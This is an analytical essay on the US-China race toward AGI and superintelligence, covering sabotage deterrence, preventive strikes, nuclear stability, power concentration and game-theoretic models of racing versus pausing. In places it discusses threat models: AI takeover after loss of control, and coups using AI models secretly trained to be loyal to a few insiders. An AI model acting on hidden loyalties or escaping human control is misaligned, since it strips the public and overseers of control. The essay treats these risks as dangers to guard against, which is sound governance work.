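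Companies are also trying to make their systems harder to break into. If they succeed, the mildest forms of attack would no longer work, leaving the ones most likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Red lines are also hard to draw. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, so no event as obvious as a missile launch marks the start of an intelligence explosion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. A vague one leaves more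 room for misunderstanding. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on inspections and clear communication to settle what counts as a dangerous project, which requires a good deal of cooperation between countries that are threatening each other.

The American AI industry would also be difficult to cripple because it is large and spread among several companies. Disabling one company's data center might do little more than help its competitors. Mueller expects that crippling the industry with missiles would take much more than a few small strikes. MAIM applies better to a single government project in the desert, which is one more reason to be wary of merging the American companies.

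Sabotage could also escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a cyberattack would be easier to hide because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. But a government might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a country that was already losing the race. Mueller, citing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, compares such a country to a chess player happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

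In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country leads the race. This would make an attack less useful without requiring China's agreement. It would also weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if each side can disable the other's projects.

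### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applies research on the causes of preventive war to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports that the risk is greater if leaders believe in very powerful AI.

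Beijing might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work. Mueller suggests China could be content to see the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would destroy the research China hoped to learn from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some further reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, although China had no bomb to retaliate with until 1964. An attack on either country's AI industry today would be an attack on a nuclear power. But leaders sometimes gamble when they expect to lose anyway. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat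 in the race might feel similarly.

American analysts have openly discussed attacking China first. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It considers sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, that such talk was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and might one day become official policy. Reports like Stokes's could make an American promise of restraint harder to believe, even though a think tank's exercise is not a war plan.

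Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what China and the United States would risk against each other.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, rejects the first premise of the Manhattan Trap. He argues that a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them to escape nuclear deterrence.

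A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and no one could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligence could not be confident of success. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys and random movements, or by hiding missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile defense would not rule out retaliation, because the defender could smuggle nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

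North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a country that came second in the race would still have its deterrent, so China would have less reason to attack an American project and the United States would have less reason to race.

Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He considers such powers fanciful, but Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. His argument is strong on the physical difficulties of disarming a nuclear power but less conclusive about abilities no one has foreseen.

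Even if deterrence would survive, leaders might not believe it. China could attack out of a mistaken fear of American ASI, and the United States could race out of a mistaken fear of Chinese ASI. Mueller therefore advises whoever leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. Warnings about superintelligence that are meant to win support for a treaty could also persuade a government to strike.

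### Whether speed could make war less likely

Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments know that something powerful is coming but not how far their rivals have got. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. AGI might then help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

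Kreps's argument works only if governments can follow one another's progress, for example through published tests and the amount of compute in use. In a race, both sides have reasons to hide their progress. Kreps acknowledges that a country that is open about its progress could lose out to one that is not, but she hopes both would accept some openness to avoid a disastrous miscalculation.

Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the dangerous period is already short, and further speed would mainly leave less time to build hotlines and agree on rules. Brundage points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after long investment in diplomacy and contacts between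 the two militaries, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. Kreps's case for speed is weaker than her case for openness, which is a good one.

### Taiwan and the automation of nuclear decisions

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, partly because so many of the world's advanced chips come from the island. A Chinese blockade could cut off American companies' chip supply without any strike on American soil. It would also hurt China, whose companies still depend heavily on American-designed chips. But as Washington closes off their access to those chips, China has less to lose from disrupting the supply.

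Nuclear deterrence may protect Taiwan less well than it protects the United States or China. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, although the United States could make those forces harder to find. A government with an AI advantage too small to threaten either country's survival might still be tempted to act over Taiwan, and a war there could spread to both countries' data centers.

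Faster weapons also put pressure on governments to automate their decisions. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before any human understands what is happening. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs set off a sudden collapse in stock prices.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but a country that fears a first strike has reason to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

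Some measures that would preserve deterrence carry a similar risk. Fearon mentions programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact with their commanders. This would keep an enemy's AI from interfering, but it would also keep a government from recalling them. Nuclear deterrence could therefore survive superintelligence but become more prone to accidents.

### What an agreement would change

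An agreement to slow down would reduce the fear of sudden domination as long as each country believed the other was complying. If one suspected the other of a covert project, it would face much the same decision about whether to attack as in a race.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that such a project exists, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time if there were none. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is about 30 percent. If a real project would certainly lead to domination, this chance is above the 18 percent at which the missile strike in the earlier example became the smaller risk, even though most alarms would be false. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would raise the chance to 77 percent if it confirmed the alarm and lower it to 9 percent if it did not.

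An agreement with inspections could provide that second check, while a country in an unrestrained race might have to act on the first alarm. But if a covert project could reach superintelligence within a few weeks of being detected, waiting for inspectors might look too dangerous. Limits that stop both countries well short of superintelligence would leave more time for inspections.

Brundage sees a critical difference between a preemptive strike and a threat to enforce agreed rules, because under an agreement each country knows in advance what would count as a violation. A country that broke the rules could also face milder penalties first, such as losing access to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any treaty would hold without a threat of force behind it, so an agreement might still carry some of the danger of MAIM. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s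 National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, says that checks on compliance do not have to be perfect, because countries that greatly fear a race will tolerate some uncertainty. That is plausible while nothing looks wrong, but the same fear could make them less patient once they suspect a violation.

An agreement would probably replace a constant incentive to attack with one that arises less often but more suddenly. An agreement that only limited AI development would not settle the dispute over Taiwan or stop either country from automating its military command with the AI it already had.

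## Who would hold power after one side wins

If a race ended without a war and the winner fully controlled its AI, everyone else would depend on how the winner used it. People who want the United States to win expect a Chinese victory to make dictatorship permanent and a democracy to use the same power better.

### Why a Chinese victory could be worse

Every dictator so far has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who fire on crowds and informers who report what their neighbors say. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could end this dependence. In a passage quoted in 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*, he imagined millions of robotic police officers, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and lie detectors that are almost never wrong. One leader could command the whole force, with "no more risk of coups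 or popular rebellions".

Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that AI could also help a regime persuade people, so a ruler might need less force. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections.

Dictatorships have also become less repressive when rulers died. China changed a great deal after Mao's death in 1976, because his successors wanted different policies. An AI system instructed to preserve the party's rule would not age, and its goals might never change. The United States has elections, courts and a two-term limit for presidents, so a bad American government is easier to remove.

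China's government could use AI to stay in power at home or to rule other countries, and these are different dangers. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei treats repression in China as a reason for other countries to fear China, although he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from it. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* prompted a similar dispute over whether the Communist Party wants to dominate the world. One participant replied that China would obviously take over the world if a monopoly on superintelligence made this easy, cheap and almost certain to succeed. That is plausible, but it assumes that governments in general would behave this way, so it is also a reason to worry about the US government.

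China could build robotic police even if it lost the race to superintelligence, because it would need only capable AI and a lot of robots, and a country seven months behind could have both. An American victory would therefore protect people in China only if the United States used its superiority to coerce or overthrow their government, which is far more dangerous than just building superintelligence first.

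### Plans for a democratic winner

In 2024, Amodei described what a democratic winner might do, in a plan he called the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes it at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this exchange to Atoms for Peace, the American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. In his account, as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

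Aschenbrenner also wanted the winner to set safety rules for everyone else. Without them, another country could build a misaligned superintelligence a few months later. But to enforce the rules, the winner would have to monitor computing worldwide and threaten anyone who refused to comply, which would amount to governing the world in at least that respect.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whose instructions AGI would follow. Its builders would have to decide, and the obvious choice is their project's own governing board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board itself would then decide whether to give up that power. The note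 calls these abilities speculative, and they depend on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project.

The first project's voting rules matter if it might become a world government. Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted by size. One vote per person would let a country gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, while one vote per country would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person, each, as the United States. The members would renegotiate the arrangement after some years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their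 sovereignty.

Current American policy has little in common with this. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration talks of dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much, because the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Even a well-meaning coalition would have trouble reassuring outsiders, because once it had won, they could not punish it for breaking its word.

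### How an American victory could end in tyranny

Seizing power in the United States, as in China, has required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied how AI could remove this need and make possible what they call an AI-enabled coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A few people at an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to themselves, and the government might later put those models in charge of weapons. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup and hack any computer systems that stood in the way.

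The first of these could begin lawfully. Each time an agency replaced staff with AI, it could say it was saving money, and the public might not notice the danger until most of the people who could have refused an illegal order were gone.

A company could also seize power. According to Forethought, the chief executive, or the board and largest shareholders, would by default control a privately built AGI, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or win it over. But the government starts with far more force, can watch the company and would probably take control once the company became too powerful. That would remove the danger of a company seizing power, but it would be dangerous in another way because the government would be setting up the most powerful project in history in a hurry.

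Competition with foreign autocracies already produces tools that governments can use at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* described an Anthropic contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude models were running on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data company whose software the US immigration agency uses to track down migrants. None of this amounts to a coup, but the article concluded that the products of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could strengthen autocracy in the country he wants to protect.

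Racing probably makes such abuses harder to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race encourages secrecy, while the public needs openness to hold developers to account. A race also leaves less time to pass new laws. A single national project would leave even fewer people able to object. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommend to reduce the danger of a race could therefore make a coup easier. But even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that having many developers makes it harder to agree on high safety standards.

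Some protections against a seizure of power would slow AI development only slightly. Companies can train their models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors can check those models for hidden loyalties, and Congress and the courts can have access to AI as capable as the president's. A government could adopt all of these protections while racing, but a president who wanted unchecked power would have no reason to.

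### Whether arriving first gives dominance

Both the hope of an American victory and the fear of a Chinese one depend on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how far ahead a country would have to be to gain one. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing often seem to assume that reaching one particular level gives a country power over everyone below it.

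A country might not get far enough ahead, for several reasons. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and even a good design takes time to manufacture, especially while robots remain limited. If each advance takes more computing power than the last, pushing the frontier forward is also harder than catching up. A rival can also steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. In 2025 experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3. OpenAI has since tightened its security, but reaching the top two levels would take much longer than a few months.

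An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a very long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a person or government can dominate only by staying in control of the AI, and that an explosion makes this harder. The faster AI improves, the more likely it is that the AI itself would hold power instead. This makes human dominance less likely, though a lucky or skillful developer might still keep control. They accept that their arguments are not conclusive and reduce the expected benefit of winning only modestly.

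Other countries would try to stop the United States from dominating them. States have often banded together against a country that was becoming too strong. Forethought suggests that they could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking supplies until the leader shared its model. Some of those supplies come from American allies, which might also fear an American monopoly. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A country with superintelligence would have far more power than the United States had then, but its rivals would start resisting before the superintelligence was built. Bringing allies into the project would leave fewer countries to resist, though China would still have strong reasons to do so.

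These doubts apply equally to both countries. If theft would soon erase an American lead, it would probably erase a Chinese one too. A Chinese victory would then be much less likely to mean permanent rule over the world, and the United States would lose less by refusing to race.

### What racing is worth if control may fail

The discussion so far has assumed that the winner keeps control of its AI. Tegmark thinks it probably would not, and he calls the entente a delusion for that reason. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. He considers this a suicide race because he believes people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the winner did lose control, he argues, Amodei's "eternal 1991" would become an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

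How much it matters which country wins depends on how likely humans are to lose control of the superintelligence. If the chance is 95 percent, the winner hardly matters, but if it is 20 percent, there is still an 80 percent chance that the winner's character matters a great deal. Tegmark, who has worked on AI safety since 2017, judges it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time if development continues at full speed, but Amodei disagrees.

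*Against racing to AGI* expresses the disagreement as payoffs to one country. The first column shows the payoffs as advocates of racing see them, and the second also takes into account the dangers of a race and the doubts about dominance.

| What happens | Payoff according to advocates of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
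| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true with the second set, because a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But it still gains something by racing if its rival races, so under these payoffs it never does worse by racing than by holding back.

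Their case for restraint therefore needs another basis, and they offer two. One is that restraint makes China less likely to race. If an American race would certainly lead China to race too, racing is worth 1 to the US. Holding back is worth 3 if China also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so it is better if the chance that China holds back is above one third. With the advocates' payoffs, that chance would have to be above two thirds. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so these fractions are just illustrative.

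Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that human extinction may instead be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both countries race could fall below zero, and a country would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. They leave this question open, although it could reverse their answer for what a country should do when its rival is racing, the case that most worries advocates of racing.

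### Power under an agreement

An agreement could also concentrate power. The danger is smallest if the agreement only limits development, because while it holds, no government has superintelligence, the most powerful tool of repression. But both governments would keep the AI they already had, which is good enough for a great deal of surveillance, and Beijing could still use it against its own citizens.

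Enforcement could also become oppressive. Inspectors might at first need access only to large data centers. If better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers, as Rendall and colleagues expect, enforcement could require monitoring those too. A government with that power could spy on journalists and political opponents and defend almost any intrusion as a safety measure.

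Countries outside the agreement might also fare badly. Tegmark expects that once China and the United States had restrained their own companies, they would jointly force other countries to adopt similar standards. This would make it harder for a reckless developer to move abroad, but it would also let two governments decide which technologies everyone else could have. Other countries might resent that as much as they would American dominance.

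A joint project to build superintelligence would be more dangerous than a limit on developing it, because the project would create the power that people fear. If Washington and Beijing each had a veto, neither could easily use the AI against the other, but they might agree to use it to keep themselves in office. *AI 2040* proposes spreading AI capability across several companies and countries to avoid this.

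Forethought argues against giving every country a share of control. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31 percent. The survey asked about people's own countries, so it is only indirect evidence of how their governments would run a shared AI project. Forethought adds that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding that coalition to the whole world multiplies it by far less.

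That is a good argument against one-person rule, and a coalition of democracies would make an American victory less likely to end in dictatorship. But the coalition would leave out China, so it would not end the race and is no substitute for an agreement with Beijing.

### How bad tyranny is compared with extinction

"Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan for people who would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials might think the same way about AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought this comparison was crucial to the dispute, and guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than an AI catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it.

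To see how the comparison affects the choice, count extinction as 1 and permanent tyranny as t. The percentages below are invented.

| Outcome | Race | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after loss of control | 20% | 12% |
| Permanent rule by Beijing | 5% | 15% |
| Permanent rule by a small American group | 6% | 2% |
| Permanent rule by a joint regime | 0% | 4% |

If we count only extinction and rule by Beijing, the harm from a race is 20 + 5t and the harm from an agreement is 12 + 15t, where t is how bad permanent tyranny is relative to extinction. Racing is then safer if t is above 0.8, which holds for someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction but not for someone who thinks it is half as bad. Including rule by the American group raises the threshold to about 1.33, so racing is safer only for people who think permanent tyranny is more than about a third worse than extinction.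 Including rule by the joint regime as well lowers it back to 0.8.

One reason to think t is below 1 is that people living under a tyranny are at least alive. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans the other way on a related question. Companies train AI systems to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But if an AI took over, its training would have at least partly failed, and Davidson expects future systems to spend much more of their training on tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The note is rough, and its comparison differs slightly from the one in the table because an AI that took over might leave people alive.

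If Davidson is right, permanent rule by a small American group should frighten people as much as permanent rule by Beijing. The case for racing then depends on an American victory being much less likely than a Chinese one to end in dictatorship. If the chance of an American dictatorship after a race were 16 percent instead of 6, racing and the agreement would carry the same total risk of tyranny, and the agreement would be safer no matter how bad tyranny is.

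## When restraint serves each state's own interest

A government that dreads every outcome of a race may still join it because it expects its rival to race. People who think an agreement is hopeless usually call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. If the race to ASI works like this, a state does better by racing even when it is certain its rival won't, and it has a reason to break any promise to hold back.

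Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects its rival to. If they are right, diplomacy would be easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement has to punish cheating heavily enough to outweigh the gain. It would mainly have to convince each government that the other is complying.

### Which dilemma it is

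*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how a race between two countries can shift between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. In the model, each country chooses a careful or a faster route to AGI. If either hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the danger of a catastrophe. If only one hurries, the careful country still arrives first with probability x. Hurrying against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) times the difference in payoff between winning and losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when that gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma when it is smaller.

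Suppose two careful countries are equally likely to win, a careful country still wins 20 percent of the time against one that hurries, and winning is worth 1 more than losing. Hurrying against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, a gain worth 0.3, so joint restraint is stable if the shared harm from hurrying is above 0.3. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

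Even a small chance of catastrophe may be enough to create a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares winning and catastrophe with a world in which nobody builds ASI. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. One reader objected that a selfish leader could value winning far more than the post assumes, because ASI might let them live almost forever.

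*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The paper leaves catastrophe out of this formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Some governments may well think that way, but this does not show that they are right about their own interests.

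Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates the mistake with rival cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates. The fact that they are racing does not show that the horses contain treasure.

### When a moratorium could hold

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Edward Roussel and six colleagues ask when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses, and the better choice depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where a loss is worth nothing. The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The fourth quantity is technological uncertainty, and the greater it is, the less being ahead or racing affects who wins.

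In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a catastrophe could be no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, so that a state can fear extinction much more than defeat. They find four situations:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
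- **Preemption:** both states race, even if they know it will probably end badly.

In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the researchers were estimating how dangerous AI is, and the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than careful development. If careful development is risky too, the difference could be much smaller than 15 points.

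Their formulas show how severe a catastrophe must be for restraint to serve each state's interest. In one case, two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and the uncertainty is 0.1, so a small lead strongly affects who wins. Both states race if the catastrophe's severity, C, is below about 1.6. They are in the Trust situation if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still gets everything but the uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to change who wins.

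A state will race if it considers extinction only slightly worse than defeat, but it has a reason to seek an agreement if it considers extinction several times worse. For equally matched rivals, a race and a moratorium are both stable across a wide range between these two cases, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do.

### When only the leader would pause

Subversion becomes possible once the lead is almost as large as the ground a state would lose by pausing. Suppose a pause would set American progress back by a little over five months. A seven-month lead is then 0.2 on the model's scale. If the winner gets everything and the uncertainty is 0.1, the United States would pause whatever China did if C exceeded about 1.4, but China would pause only if C exceeded about 3.6. Between those values, the United States pauses and China races, even though both fear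 a catastrophe equally.

China races because it has more to gain from racing. If both states paused, China would win 12 percent of the time, but if it raced while the United States paused, it would win 38 percent of the time. The United States would still win 62 percent of the time, so it can be careful and still probably win.

A US pause would also make the world safer in this example, even if China kept racing. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only China races, a catastrophe happens only if China wins and its AI then escapes control, which has about a 6 percent chance.

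An American pause would therefore not prove that China would follow. China might need another reason to pause, such as a share of the benefits. If losing the race safely were worth 0.3 to China instead of 0, it would pause once C was above about 2.2 rather than 3.6.

These results depend on how long the safety work takes. If a pause set the United States back by 21 months, a seven-month lead would be only 0.05 on the model's scale, and Subversion would disappear. Both states would race if C were below about 2.2. If C were between 2.2 and 6.4, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. People who think alignment needs years, as Lifland does, should therefore expect even a frightened American government to want China's agreement before a long pause.

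The model probably overestimates how well a state would fare if it paused while a rival kept racing. In the model, "pausing" means taking every precaution, and a state that does so can still build ASI first. Under a real moratorium, a state would give up that chance for as long as the halt lasted.

Fudenberg and Koh find a milder version of the same pattern in their model of two AI companies, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the more capable company has gone beyond it. A follower adds no danger while it is behind, so it races until it catches up. The leader may stop and wait for safety research or for its rival. Once the companies are level, both may pause. Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable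 when it is high. Faster safety research narrows the range of dangers at which racing is stable, but racing remains stable if the danger is low enough.

### The suicide region

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the fear of catastrophe does not restrain a race once it is under way. Tan considers two states that are close to having AGI, each comparing deploying it first with letting the other deploy it first. If the AGI escapes control, both states suffer equally, whoever built it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

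Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and coming second is worth −20. A state would much prefer that nobody deploy, which is worth 0, but if it believes its rival is about to deploy, going first is better by 7. If each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, deploying first is worth −193 and coming second −200, so going first is still better by 7.

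Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments that would once have been worth the risk become bad bets, and the states make them anyway. In nuclear deterrence, a more destructive war gives a state more reason to wait, because it avoids the war it would have started by launching its missiles. Waiting to deploy AGI does not protect a state in the same way, because it is still exposed to its rival's AGI.

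Fear can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, going first is now better by 17 instead of 7. If it means a loss of 1,000, going first is better by 107. Amodei's claim that Chinese projects are less careful follows this logic. Both governments can reason this way, though at least one of them must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

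Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. In their analysis, countries choose before a race begins, while in Tan's, each country assumes that its rival is already racing. But a race can go on for years before anyone is close to AGI, and until then a racing rival could still stop.

### One example that gives both results

A single set of payoffs shows why the models give different results. Each state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if it loses, 0.5 if both show restraint and −C if either state's AI causes a catastrophe. If only one state races, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI causes a catastrophe, and otherwise it wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

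Racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15C to a state. This exceeds the 0.5 that joint restraint is worth only if C is below about 2.3, so joint restraint is stable when C is higher than that.

If the rival is already racing, a state that stays out can expect −0.15C. Suppose that joining the race adds no risk. Joining is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C, which is better by 0.425 however large C is. This is Tan's result. Now suppose instead that a second racer doubles the risk to 30 percent. Joining is then worth 0.35 − 0.3C, and staying out is better once C is above about 2.3. (That the two thresholds are the same is a coincidence of these numbers.)

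| What happens | Payoff if C is 1 | Payoff if C is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race, and the risk stays at 15% | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Both race, and the risk doubles to 30% | 0.05 | −0.85 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma whether or not a second racer adds risk. When C is 4, they are in a trust dilemma if a second racer adds no risk, but if it doubles the risk, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

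A second racer probably adds some risk, because either project could fail and a close rival gives each developer a reason to take fewer precautions. But the case for staying out depends heavily on how much risk it adds. If the risk rises only from 15 to 20 percent, a state benefits from staying out only when C is above 8.

Even if joining adds no risk, C cancels out only for a state that is certain its rival will race. With C at 4, holding back is better if the state sees more than a 63 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. With C at 10, a 27 percent chance is enough. A government that greatly fears a catastrophe therefore needs much less trust to join an agreement, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Tan's result accurately describes the last weeks of a race between states that have given up on cooperating, but it is a poor reason for them to give up earlier.

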